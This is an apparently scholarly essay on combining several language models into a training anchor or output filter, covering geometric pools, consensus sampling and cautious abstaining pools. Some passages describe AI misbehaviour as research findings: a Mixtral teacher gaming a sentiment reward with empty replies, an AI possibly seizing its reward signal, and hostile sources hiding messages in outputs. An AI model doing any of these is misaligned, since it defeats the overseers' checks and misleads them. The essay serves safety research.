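The bounds also assume a bounded reward, a finite set of candidate reward functions and good coverage. Coverage means that no model within a given KL distance of the anchor makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the anchor does. For long responses, $C$ is extremely large. A model only 0.66 nats from the anchor can put 1% of its output on a single response with an anchor probability of $10^{-31}$, which requires $C$ to be at least $10^{29}$. The $1/n$ bound is proportional to $C$ and also contains the factor $128\,R^2e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 7,000 for $R=1$ and 1.6 trillion for $R=5$. The rates are useful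 for comparing the two penalties in theory, but not for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

### Consensus and coverage

The two derivations, forward to linear and reverse to geometric, are cases of one theorem. Chan and colleagues measure the distance from a candidate distribution $q$ to a source $p$ with the α-divergence,

$$D_\alpha(q\|p)=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(1-\sum_y q(y)^{\alpha}p(y)^{1-\alpha}\Big),$$

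and prove that the distribution with the lowest weighted average of $D_\alpha(q\|p_k)$ is the power mean with exponent $\tau=1-\alpha$. To see why, note that the sources enter the average only through $S(y)=\sum_k w_k p_k(y)^{\tau}$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must not help, so $q(y)^{\alpha-1}S(y)$ must be the same for all responses. Solving for $q$ gives $q(y)\propto S(y)^{1/\tau}$, which is the power mean. The KL divergences appear as limits.

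| Pool | τ | α | What the pool $q$ minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0 | average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_k\Vert q)$ |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | average of $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p_k)$ |
| Harmonic | −1 | 2 | average of $\sum_y (q(y)-p_k(y))^2/p_k(y)$ |
| Minimum | −∞ | ∞ | the largest ratio $q(y)/p_k(y)$ for any source and response |

Choosing a pool therefore means choosing how to weigh disagreement between the pool and its sources. Further down the table, the penalty is larger when the pool gives a response more probability than some source does. A pool with $\tau\le0$ excludes any response to which even one source gives zero probability. Chan and colleagues describe these pools as seeking consensus and pools with $\tau>0$ as seeking coverage.

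The boundary at $\tau=0$ is sharp when sources assign exact zeros, but gradual with the tiny probabilities that real models assign. Suppose one of two equally weighted sources gives a response probability 0.5 and the other gives it $10^{-12}$. Before rescaling, the pooled value is $9.4\times10^{-4}$ for $\tau=0.1$, $7.1\times10^{-7}$ for the geometric pool and $5.3\times10^{-10}$ for $\tau=-0.1$. If the second source's probability falls further, the value for $\tau=0.1$ levels off near $4.9\times10^{-4}$, while the geometric pool's value keeps falling. Of the pools in this family that let one source lower a response's probability without limit, the geometric pool is the mildest.

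The theorem does not establish which divergence a developer should care about. The standard penalty is a reason to choose the geometric pool only if the developer wants the trained model to stay close to each source separately.

### The characterisation by updating

The axiomatic argument for the geometric pool relies on external Bayesianity, the requirement that updating and pooling give the same result in either order. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, showed that, under certain regularity conditions, only the geometric pool with non-negative weights that sum to one satisfies it. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the externally Bayesian rules and gave conditions under which such a rule must be geometric.

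The main extra condition is locality, which requires the pooled probability of an outcome to depend only on the sources' probabilities for that outcome (Roche, 2019, *Composite Bayesian inference*). The geometric pool meets this condition only before rescaling, because $F$ depends on all the outcomes.

The argument parallels the additivity argument for the linear pool, with multiplication in place of addition. Let $G$ be the function that combines the sources' probabilities for a response before rescaling. An update multiplies source $k$'s probability of $y$ by $\ell(y)$ and divides it by a constant $c_k$ so that the source's probabilities still sum to one. These constants differ between sources and depend on the rest of each distribution, but they must not affect the pooled odds between any two responses. So multiplying one source's probabilities by a constant must multiply $G$ by the same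 factor for every response. Among well-behaved functions, only products of powers, $\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k}$, have this property. Multiplying every source's probability of $y$ by $\ell(y)$ multiplies this product by $\ell(y)^{\sum_k w_k}$, which matches the update only if the weights sum to one.

Without the locality requirement, other rules are also externally Bayesian. For example, a developer can multiply the geometric pool by a fixed function of the response, such as one that halves the weight of anything on a blocklist, though the resulting rule violates unanimity. Roche also describes a version in which the weights vary with the outcome. It compares each outcome with a fixed reference outcome and is externally Bayesian as long as the weights for each outcome sum to one. It could give a safety-trained source most of the weight on chemistry and much less on poetry.

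Wagner (2010) extends the axiom to uncertain evidence, which changes the odds between possibilities without ruling any out. For discrete distributions, a rule is externally Bayesian if and only if it commutes with this kind of update, provided the update is defined by how much the odds change rather than by the new probabilities. The reward tilt is such an update because it multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on their rewards.

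### Pooling as learning from others

Philosophers have also asked whether pooling gives the result that an ideal reasoner would reach after hearing everyone's opinion. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be fair to the members of a group but lacks an epistemic justification, which conflicts with Pettigrew's accuracy argument. They recommend geometric pooling when the members' opinions rest on shared information and multiplicative pooling when each member has private information.

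Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove a stronger result for a special case. Several agents share a prior that gives every possibility some probability. Each privately learns a true fact, updates on it and announces the full resulting distribution. Everyone knows which facts each agent could have learned, so everyone can infer from the announcements what each did learn. An ideal listener would therefore update the prior on all the facts together. Geometric pooling is the only rule that always gives this result. Linear pooling with positive weights gives it only when all the agents learned the same fact.

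In a detective version of one of their examples, four suspects are at first equally likely to be guilty. One detective rules out the fourth, and another rules out the second and third. Only the first suspect remains, so the geometric pool gives that suspect probability 1. The equal-weight linear pool gives the first suspect 0.42 and still gives the fourth 0.25, even though one detective has ruled out the fourth.

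A similar case could arise with language models if two teams start from the same base model, and one removes every response that fails a safety filter while the other removes every response that fails a fact check. If both do this perfectly, the geometric pool of their models is the base model restricted to responses that pass both tests. The linear pool also keeps responses that pass only one.

The theorem depends on agents assigning exactly zero probability to the possibilities they exclude. Among the possibilities that no agent excludes, every agent's distribution is proportional to the prior, so the theorem holds for any non-zero weights that sum to one. Real training makes bad responses rarer but doesn't reduce their probability to zero. If the safety team made dangerous responses 1,000 times less likely and the fact-checking team left them alone, the equal-weight geometric pool would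 make them only about 32 times less likely relative to other responses. Multiplying the two teams' changes to the base model would preserve the whole factor of 1,000. Roche explains that weights that sum to one treat the sources as fully redundant, so the pool gives their combined evidence too little weight when they contribute separate information.

Another defence appeals to geometric maximisation, which judges a prediction by the geometric average of the probability it gives to the truth. By this standard, lowering the probability of the truth from 0.02 to 0.01 is much worse than lowering it from 0.92 to 0.91. Despite its name, geometric maximisation leads to the linear pool, because if one source is right and each weight is the chance that its source is the right one, the weighted mixture has the highest geometric average. The approach does have an advantage when sources make different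 distinctions, such as when one only separates refusals from other responses, because one can still maximise the average over whatever each source distinguishes.

The logarithm of that probability is the logarithmic score. It is the only proper scoring rule that ignores the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* points out. It supports the geometric pool once the goal is a guarantee. From the definition of $g$,

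$$\log g(y)-\sum_k w_k\log p_k(y)=-\log F$$

for every $y$ that all the sources allow. The geometric pool therefore beats the sources' average score by the same amount whatever happens, and no other distribution has a better worst case, since raising one probability means lowering another. In the drug example the gain is 0.45 nats for all three responses. The linear pool gains 1.27 nats if the right response is one of the two disputed ones, but nothing if it is the referral to a pharmacist.

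### When one source gives zero

The standard objection to the geometric pool is that a single source can eliminate an output by assigning it zero probability, even if all the others favour it. Baccelli and Stewart quote Genest and Zidek's remark, in a classic review, that zeros "constitute vetos". No reward can undo such a veto under the reverse penalty. The characterisation theorem does not resolve the objection, because the 1986 paper (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) covers only densities that are positive almost everywhere.

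Exact zeros mostly come from software that cuts off unlikely tokens before sampling, and a developer can avoid them by scoring responses with the full distributions. Smoothing can limit the effect of the very small probabilities that remain. Suppose two of three equally weighted sources give a response probability 0.3 and the third gives it zero. Mixing just 0.01% of the linear pool into each source raises the response's geometric mean from zero to about 0.012. The developer has to choose the amount without help from the axioms. The developer also has to smooth only once, before any updating, because smoothing again after each update breaks external Bayesianity.

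Others defend the veto as the purpose of the rule. In Baccelli and Stewart's setting, an agent's zero means it has conclusive evidence against a possibility, so pooling in a way that still gives the possibility some probability disregards that evidence. Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* takes it as an axiom that if any member is certain of something, the group should be certain of it too. A group that obeys this axiom and updates correctly on public information also updates correctly on private information. Dietrich calls the failure of linear pooling to update properly a "death penalty for the averaging rule". The veto is attractive for safety because one careful source is enough to suppress a dangerous answer.

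This defence works only if low probabilities come from knowledge. A source that has learned to avoid instructions for making a nerve agent gives them a tiny probability, but a source that cannot write Welsh also gives a tiny probability to a correct answer in Welsh. The geometric pool suppresses both in the same way. Weights that vary with the outcome, as in Roche's version, could remove the second source's influence on Welsh answers, but the developer would need to know in advance where each source is incompetent.

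## The case for cautious pools that may abstain

A linear pool gives some probability to any response that at least one source could produce, and a geometric pool does so for any response that every source could produce. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a strong optimiser can exploit such responses even when their probability is very small. They propose an anchor that gives each response the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis. This leaves some probability unassigned, which the model must use for abstaining or asking for help.

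### How an optimiser exploits a mixture

Cohen and colleagues study an anchor that imitates a trusted person. Training the anchor makes KL(person‖anchor) small, and the usual penalty keeps KL(trained model‖anchor) small, but these two constraints don't limit KL(trained model‖person). Suppose the person never does a certain harmful thing, the anchor and the trained model both do it 1% of the time, and all three otherwise behave alike. Then KL(person‖anchor) is about 0.01 nats and KL(trained model‖anchor) is zero, but KL(trained model‖person) is infinite.

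A Bayesian imitator has good reason to keep that 1%. It weights many hypotheses about the person by how well each fits the record so far, then averages their predictions. This makes it a linear pool whose sources are hypotheses. Two hypotheses that have agreed in every past situation keep their relative weights, even if they disagree completely about a situation that has never come up.

The paper's main theorem turns this into a bound on the penalty. It assumes Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives each a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits. Adding $L$ bits of code to any hypothesis that fits the record can make it behave as before until some unprecedented event, then follow a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The altered hypothesis has at least $2^{-L}$ times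 the weight of the original, and the record cannot change that ratio because the event has never happened. Since the same alteration works for every hypothesis, at least $2^{-L}$ of the total weight is on hypotheses that follow this plan when the event happens. Copying a source of weight $w$ incurs a penalty of at most $\log(1/w)$, so switching to the plan incurs a total penalty of at most $L$ bits, or $0.69L$ nats, over the rest of the model's existence.

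The extra code has to describe the event, the reward and the target reward level, and these descriptions can all be short. Its length does not depend on how safe the person is or how much data the imitator has seen. As the data grows, more simple events stop being unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest event that is still unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

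The theorem is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often is, since a capable system might secure its reward by taking control of the reward signal. No real system performs Solomonoff induction, so they also ran an experiment. They trained Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art predictive model, to play a teacher in 256-token conversations. A small classifier scored the student's replies for positive sentiment, which served as the reward, and the original Mixtral was the anchor. They had trouble tuning a penalty of fixed strength, so they capped the total divergence per conversation at either 10 nats, which is only about 0.04 nats per token, or 20 nats.

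The trained teachers learned to send empty replies. These tended to produce empty replies from the student, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teachers used much of their allowance of nats on the first few turns, after which the original model itself was likely to continue with empty replies. With 20 nats, they also switched to single spacing, which made room for more turns. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's conversations over those of the 10-nat teachers in 85% of comparisons, and over those of the 20-nat teachers in 89%.

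A limit of 10 nats lets a model adopt any behaviour that the anchor shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student's remarks with silence, so the trained model was probably further from people than from the anchor. The plan in the proof is simple because it is optimal, but silence is not simple for that reason, so the experiment did not confirm the whole theory. The result also dates from 2024 and comes from a handful of training runs on a model that is now several generations old. Newer models may be better at ruling out such behaviour, and newer training methods may be better at finding it, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with either.

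### The minimum over plausible hypotheses

The alternative replaces the average with a minimum. The imitator ranks its hypotheses by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and $\alpha=0.1$, it keeps the first three and drops the last, which would need a weight of at least 0.10. It then gives each response $y$ the lowest probability, $\nu(y)$, that any hypothesis it kept assigns to $y$. The trusted person's true distribution is $\mu(y)$.

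If $\mu$ is among the remaining hypotheses, then $\nu(y)\le\mu(y)$ for every $y$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\nu)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\nu(y)}\;\ge\;\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu).$$

Every model within $b$ nats of the minimum is thus within $b$ nats of the person, even though the developer could not use the person as an anchor directly. If the person would never do something, no model at a finite divergence from $\nu$ does it. The condition on $\mu$ is mild in theory, because Cohen, Hutter and Nanda showed earlier that the true hypothesis stays among the remaining hypotheses forever with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times its prior weight.

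The same two-line argument applies to source models. Capping the divergence from the minimum of several models also caps the divergence from each of them at the same level, so one safe source is enough, even if the developer doesn't know which one it is.

However, the minima add up to less than one wherever the hypotheses disagree. In the drug example they are 0.50, 0.01 and 0.01, which leaves 0.48 unassigned. Rescaling would raise the probability of the invented dose from 0.01 to 0.019, which is more than source A gives it, so the inequality in the proof would fail. Without rescaling, a model that always answers has a divergence of at least $-\log 0.52$, or 0.65 nats. If the cap is lower than that, the model must sometimes abstain.

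Cohen and colleagues would have the imitator ask a human for help on those occasions. In the earlier theory, the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the imitator asks with a probability above, say, 10% only finitely many times. But the imitator is intractable, and nobody has a good approximation. The obvious substitute is an ensemble of trained models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse it where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. An anchor that forbids radically inhuman behaviour may also hold back a model that could do better than people.

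### The copyright algorithms

Both the minimum and the geometric pool had already appeared in work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any protected work, one of the two models has never seen it and would reproduce it only by chance. They then pool the two models with either the minimum or the equal-weight geometric mean, and rescale the result.

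Let $T$ be the total variation distance between the models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The minima add up to $1-T$, so after rescaling, any set of responses is at most $1/(1-T)$ times as likely under the minimum pool as under either model. In the drug example this factor is 1.92. The geometric pool limits only the *average* log-ratio between the pool and each model, so bounding the probability of copying also requires assuming that the log-ratio is rarely far from its average.

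Vyas and colleagues applied the pools token by token to two language models with 350 million parameters. Neither pool made predictions worse. The guaranteed log-ratio averaged 0.228 per token for the minimum, about 7% of the entropy of a token, and 0.058 for the geometric pool. If every token reached the minimum's average, a 200-token response could be more than $10^{13}$ times as likely as under the safe model. That is acceptable for copyright, because a model that has never seen a particular 200-token passage produces it with a probability below $10^{-190}$. But a safe model may well give some dangerous answer with a probability of $10^{-6}$. Multiplying that by $10^{13}$ gives a bound above 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often the pool gives that answer.

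The guarantee has gaps even for copyright. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026) constructs a training method for which the minimum pool reproduces a protected work with certainty when a user describes the work's ideas. One model has memorised the work and gives it probability 1, so every other response has a minimum of zero. The second model gives the work only a tiny probability, but rescaling raises this to 1 because no other response has a positive minimum. The bound still holds, because $T$ is almost 1 on that prompt and the permitted factor is therefore enormous. A version that abstained instead of rescaling would almost always have returned no response. Cohen also proves that a small limit on each prompt does not stop a user from extracting the whole data set over many prompts.

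### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues build abstention into the procedure. Their method, consensus sampling, needs only the ability to draw responses from each of $K$ sources and to compute any response's probability under all of them. The developer chooses $s$, the number of sources assumed to be safe, and $R$, the maximum number of attempts. Let $p_{(1)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(K)}(y)$ be the source probabilities of a response in increasing order, and write

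$$c(y)=\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y),\qquad m(y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(y).$$

Each attempt has two steps:

1. Pick a source at random and draw a response $y$ from it.
2. Return $y$ with probability $c(y)/m(y)$, the average of its $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all $K$.

If all $R$ attempts fail, the procedure abstains. When only one source assigns a response high probability, the response's average probability across sources is high but its lowest probabilities are low, so the procedure seldom accepts it.

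The chance that an attempt produces and accepts $y$ is $m(y)\cdot c(y)/m(y)=c(y)$. The chance that it accepts anything is $Z=\sum_y c(y)$, so the abstention rate is $(1-Z)^R$. Let $U$ be any set of unsafe responses. For each response, the average of its $s$ lowest probabilities is at most its average probability over any particular $s$ sources. The chance that one attempt returns a response in $U$ is therefore at most the mean risk of the $s$ safest sources, and the chance over $R$ attempts is at most $R$ times that.

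With two sources and $s=1$, $c$ is the smaller of the two probabilities for each output. In the drug example $Z=0.52$, so one attempt abstains 48% of the time and returns the invented dose 1% of the time. Five attempts abstain only 2.5% of the time and return the invented dose 1.9% of the time, below the bound of 5%. Setting $s=K$ instead gives the linear pool, which never abstains. The risk bound holds even if only one source is safe, but then a hostile source can force the procedure to abstain by giving low probabilities to everything the safe one produces. Kalai and colleagues can bound the abstention rate only if most of the sources are safe and the safe ones overlap. For three sources, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the abstention rate is at most $0.9^R$. Getting it below 10% could take 22 attempts, which would make the bound on risk 22 times higher than for a single attempt.

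They also prove that no procedure can lower both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk factor, and they show that hostile sources can hide little information in a response. Whatever the hostile sources do, the result is the same as drawing $R$ responses from the safe sources and letting an adversary choose which to return, if any. That choice carries at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or 2 bits when $R = 3$, although the bits accumulate over repeated prompts.

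The median pool was their starting point, and as an anchor it has an advantage that they did not need. Let $S$ be a safe majority of the sources and let $\Omega=\sum_y\min_{k\in S}p_k(y)$ be its overlap. The median then always lies between the lowest and the highest probability in $S$. The highest is no more than the sum over $S$, and the medians add up to at least $\Omega$. So the rescaled pool satisfies

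$$p_{\mathrm{med}}(U)\le\frac1\Omega\sum_{k\in S}p_k(U).$$

If two of three sources are safe, each with a risk of 0.1%, and their overlap is 0.2, the median pool's risk stays below 1% whatever the third source does. Kalai and colleagues abandoned the median because nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently, and because its bound requires a majority of safe sources and depends on their overlap, which the developer cannot know. The sampling problem doesn't arise when the pool is used as an anchor in training, since an anchor only has to score finished responses, but the bound still requires a safe majority and depends on an unknown overlap.

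#### The two experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling on artificial sources that produce strings of 64 random bits. Of the two safe sources, one was uniform and the other produced ones with a probability of 0.52 per bit. The unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. They ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each $R$ from 1 to 5. Short messages often got through, as expected, because a random string contains a given one-bit message half the time. Longer messages almost never did. For 16 bits, an equal mixture of the sources would output the message a third of the time, while the bound for consensus sampling with $R=5$ is below one in 10,000. The two safe sources overlap by about 0.87, so the formula gives an abstention rate of 56% for one attempt and 6% for five.

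The second experiment used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B with 30 prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in images that looked ordinary. A mixture would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With 30 prompts, finding no unsafe images is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

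The ordinary sources in this experiment were the same model sampled twice, so they overlapped completely. The unsafe source gave all its probability to its own images, which made them easy to reject. $Z$ is then one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, close to the observed rates. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works on real image probabilities, but two independently trained models would be a much harder case.

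#### A successor that always answers

Abstention is the obvious thing to improve, and *reliable consensus sampling*, from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), eliminates it. The method keeps rejected candidates and, if every attempt fails, returns one of those that came closest to acceptance. In simulations with a minority of unsafe sources, 83% of all requests got an answer from a safe source, compared with 20% for the original method.

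That measure counts an abstention as a failure. The original method abstained on 72% of requests and returned an unsafe source's answer on about 8%, compared with 17% for its successor. When the unsafe sources colluded, these shares rose to about 16% and 32%. The successor answers far more often but is about twice as likely to return an unsafe source's answer, so it is worse for a developer who regards abstention as safe.

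### When the sources barely overlap

The strongest objection to all these rules is that good models may barely overlap on long responses, as Kalai and colleagues concede. For two sources, the overlap (the sum of the minima) is at most $F$, the sum of the geometric means. If $F$ is 0.99 at every token, the overlap after 1,000 tokens is at most about 0.00004. Consensus sampling with $s=1$ would then need about 16,000 attempts to answer half the time, and the bound on risk would grow by the same factor.

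Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) found this problem with much less text in *Defense via Consensus*. They taught two models to end every response with a joke, and each model also learned its own opening word. Consensus sampling on complete responses abstained on every request, because each model assigned a very low probability to the other's opening word. In another setting, where some of the sources had learned to give bad medical advice, it returned almost no medical answers.

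One reply is that the differences need not accumulate token by token. Two models may prefer different punctuation, but a good model continues whatever convention is already in the text, so the disagreement counts only once. This is plausible for style, but it helps less when the models would make different points or order them differently.

Short or tightly constrained outputs avoid most of the difficulty. For a yes/no decision, overlap is agreement about the probability of yes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measures how often models agree on final answers, though it does not test consensus sampling itself. Four models from different families all agreed on 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, and were right on 99.5% of those. On the harder OlympiadBench, they agreed on 53% and were right on 92.5% of those. But on the science questions of GPQA, unanimous answers were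 right only 77% of the time because the models made the same mistakes, and in such cases an abstaining rule gives a confident wrong answer.

Developers could also increase the overlap between sources. Kalai and colleagues suggest that large models write short hints and that a small model, too weak to hide anything clever, writes the actual response. The large models could also check the result. Alternatively, training could move every source's distribution closer to the small model's. Vyas and colleagues got similar image models by giving them the same random noise during training. However, sources trained to resemble one another may also acquire the same faults. It would be simpler to multiply the acceptance probability by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1, but this also multiplies the bound on risk by $2^L$.

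#### Adaptive fusion

The most successful reply so far, *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024), does without abstention. It again considers two models with separate protected works, and first explains why a geometric pool with fixed weights, applied token by token, fails to prevent copying. A model that has memorised a passage gives almost all the probability to each next token, so the pool will continue the passage as long as the other model gives that token nonzero probability.

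CP-Fuse chooses new weights at every token, based on the probability each model assigns to the text so far. If one model assigns it a much higher probability, the next token comes mostly or entirely from the other. This keeps either model from dominating for long, so the response stays about equally likely under both. A token-by-token linear pool needs the opposite reweighting.

CP-Fuse was tested on two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each trained on 3,000 examples for so long that it memorised them. On Python exercises, the longest verbatim matches in the worst 5% of cases averaged about 1,400 characters for the copies alone, about 280 for the fixed geometric pool and about 70 for CP-Fuse. CP-Fuse's code passed as many tests as the copies' code. On short stories, however, the fixed pool did almost as well as CP-Fuse.

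CP-Fuse has no equivalent of the $R$-fold bound, which holds for every unsafe set. It assumes that no protected work appears in both halves of the data. Copying is also unusually easy to guard against, because one model assigns a copied passage much higher probability than the other does. CP-Fuse would not correct a harmful answer to which both models assign moderate probability.

### Abstention in a training anchor

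Nobody has yet used an abstaining rule as the anchor in reinforcement learning, and there are several obstacles. The first is that the unassigned probability has no effect on training under the usual penalty. Like $F$ in the geometric pool, the sum $Z$ of the cautious scores only adds a constant, $-\log Z$, to the divergence of every model that always answers. With a penalty of fixed strength, training therefore leads to the same model as the rescaled pool would, and the guarantee from the two-line proof no longer holds. A hard cap on the divergence restores the guarantee, because $-\log Z$ counts toward the cap. The cap has to apply to each prompt separately, because under an average cap the model could diverge too far on the one prompt where the sources disagree and offset this by diverging less on a thousand where they agree.

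A developer could instead treat abstention as one more response, with an anchor probability of $1-Z$. This requires estimating $Z$ for every prompt. Averaging $c(y)/m(y)$ over draws from the sources gives an estimate, but takes very many draws when the overlap is tiny. Abstention also needs a reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest zero, the lowest value on their scale, so that the model acts whenever it can. In the drug example, a reward for answering that is higher by $\gamma r=5$ would cut the abstention rate from 48% to 0.6%. If the reward for abstaining is too high, the model learns not to answer, much like the Mixtral teachers.

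Consensus sampling's bound applies to responses drawn from the rule itself, but training on the reward changes their probabilities. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by $\gamma r=10$, the ideal trained model can be up to about 22,000 times as likely as the anchor to give an unsafe response. The developer would need either source models with far lower risk than it wants in the final product, or to run consensus sampling again on several trained models.

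Two existing methods apply caution outside the anchor, one in the training text and the other in the reward. Narang and colleagues take the lowest probability that any source model gives each token, rescale these minimums, and train a fresh model by ordinary imitation on the resulting text. They leave reinforcement learning to future work. In the joke experiment, 301 of the new model's 320 responses ended with a joke, and none began with either source's opening word. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward cautious and leaves the anchor unchanged. The KL penalty considerably improved the model trained with an ordinary learned reward, but the model trained with the pessimistic reward did better without any penalty. A developer who can make the reward cautious enough may therefore not need a cautious anchor.

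## What becomes of agreement and independence

Every power-mean pool satisfies unanimity, as does the median pool, because the mean or median of equal numbers is that number. A narrower kind of agreement is more useful to a developer, such as every source giving an unsafe response to a particular prompt at most 10% of the time.

### A shared rate of unsafe responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and U, of which only U is unsafe. Source 1 gives A a probability of 0.89 and B 0.01, source 2 reverses these, and both give U 0.10. A and B could be the same sound advice written in each source's usual style, and U a dangerous recipe that both sources learned from the same website. The table shows the pools with equal weights. The last column gives $\gamma$ times the reward penalty on U that would bring its probability back to 0.10 under the usual KL penalty.

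| Rule | A and B, each | U | γ × penalty on U needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Geometric | 0.327 | 0.346 | 1.56 |
| Harmonic | 0.142 | 0.717 | 3.12 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.083 | 0.833 | 3.81 |
| Minimum, abstaining 88% of the time | 0.010 | 0.100 | – |

Before rescaling, every rule gives U exactly 0.10, since the sources agree on it. Their disagreement about A and B lowers the means for those two responses, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 raises all of them, including U's. This doesn't happen with the linear pool because only weighted arithmetic averages need no rescaling, as Wagner (2014) notes in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*.

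With two sources, the median is the equal-weight average, but with three it can fail. Suppose each of three sources assigns probability 0.10 to U, 0.88 to its own top safe response, and 0.01 to each of the other two sources' top responses. The median pool then assigns U a probability of 0.77.

Wheeler (2019), in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, holds that the resolution of a disagreement should not fall outside the range of views that the parties expressed. Here every source gives U a probability of 0.10, and the geometric pool raises it. A defender of geometric pooling can reply that leaving the range is sometimes correct, as in the detective example, where the two detectives gave the first suspect probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2 and the right answer was 1. But each detective had evidence against suspects that the other still considered. Source 2's 0.01 for A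 reflects only a difference in how the advice is worded, not evidence against A, so it is no reason to think U more likely.

The geometric pool's risk has a simple formula. Source $k$ gives an unsafe response $y$ the probability $P_k(U)\,p_k(y\mid U)$, which is its total risk times that response's share of the risk. Let $F_U=\sum_{y\in U}\prod_k p_k(y\mid U)^{w_k}$ be the overlap of the sources within the unsafe responses. It is at most 1 for the same reason that $F$, the overlap over all responses, is. So

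$$g(U)=\frac{F_U}{F}\prod_k P_k(U)^{w_k}\;\le\;\frac1F\prod_k P_k(U)^{w_k}.$$

The risk is at most the geometric mean of the source risks, divided by $F$. In the example, U is a single response, so $F_U=1$ and the risk equals this bound, 0.10/0.289 = 0.346.

Two sources with a risk of 0.1% each could produce a geometric pool with a risk of 0.75% at the overlap of 0.13 given earlier for 200 tokens. But one very safe source can also lower the geometric pool's risk substantially. If one source has a risk of one in a million and the other 1%, the geometric pool's risk is at most 0.075% at the same overlap, while the linear pool's is 0.5%.

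Dividing the same formula by its counterpart for the safe responses, $\bar U$, gives the odds:

$$\frac{g(U)}{g(\bar U)}=\frac{F_U}{F_{\bar U}}\prod_k\left(\frac{P_k(U)}{P_k(\bar U)}\right)^{w_k}.$$

The pooled odds of an unsafe response are the geometric mean of the source odds, times a factor equal to the sources' agreement within unsafe responses divided by their agreement within safe ones. In the example the factor is 4.8. It falls below 1 when the sources word their safe responses more alike than their unsafe ones. Suppose two sources both refuse with probability 0.90 in the same words, while one gives two harmful answers probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 and the other reverses them. The factor is then 0.6, and the risk drops from 10% to 6.25%. Geometric pooling should therefore lower the risk on prompts with one stock refusal and many possible harmful answers, but it raises the risk on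 prompts with many good answers and one common mistake.

A developer could avoid the problem by grouping the responses into "safe" and "unsafe" and pooling only those two probabilities, but this requires knowing in advance what counts as unsafe.

Abstention keeps U at 10%, but the abstaining minimum in the table answers only 12% of the time, and 83% of its answers are U. The risk figure doesn't show this because Kalai and colleagues count an abstention as safe, which is reasonable if nothing happens afterwards. But a user who keeps asking until an answer arrives is sampling from the rescaled minimum pool.

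### When every source gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo propose a different notion of agreement in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a distribution as a set of preferences as well as predictions, and take $\log p_k(y)$ as source $k$'s utility from a response $y$, on the grounds that training pushes models to raise log-probabilities. A pool $q$ is unanimously beneficial if every source expects a higher log-score from responses drawn from $q$ than from its own. Source $k$'s gain is

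$$\Delta_k=\sum_y q(y)\log p_k(y)-\sum_y p_k(y)\log p_k(y)=H(p_k)-H(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_k).$$

This reverses the roles in Pettigrew's accuracy argument, in which each source used its own distribution to work out the pool's expected score.

With linear pooling the sources cannot all gain. If $m$ is the linear pool, the weighted average of the gains is

$$\sum_k w_k\Delta_k=-\Big[H(m)-\sum_k w_kH(p_k)\Big]-\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(m\|p_k).$$

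The bracketed expression is the disagreement term from the forward-penalty derivation. Neither it nor a divergence can be negative, so the average gain is below zero unless the sources are identical. Lee, Kondor and Ngo attribute this to the linear pool choosing a source at random, which can harm the other sources if their preferences are very different.

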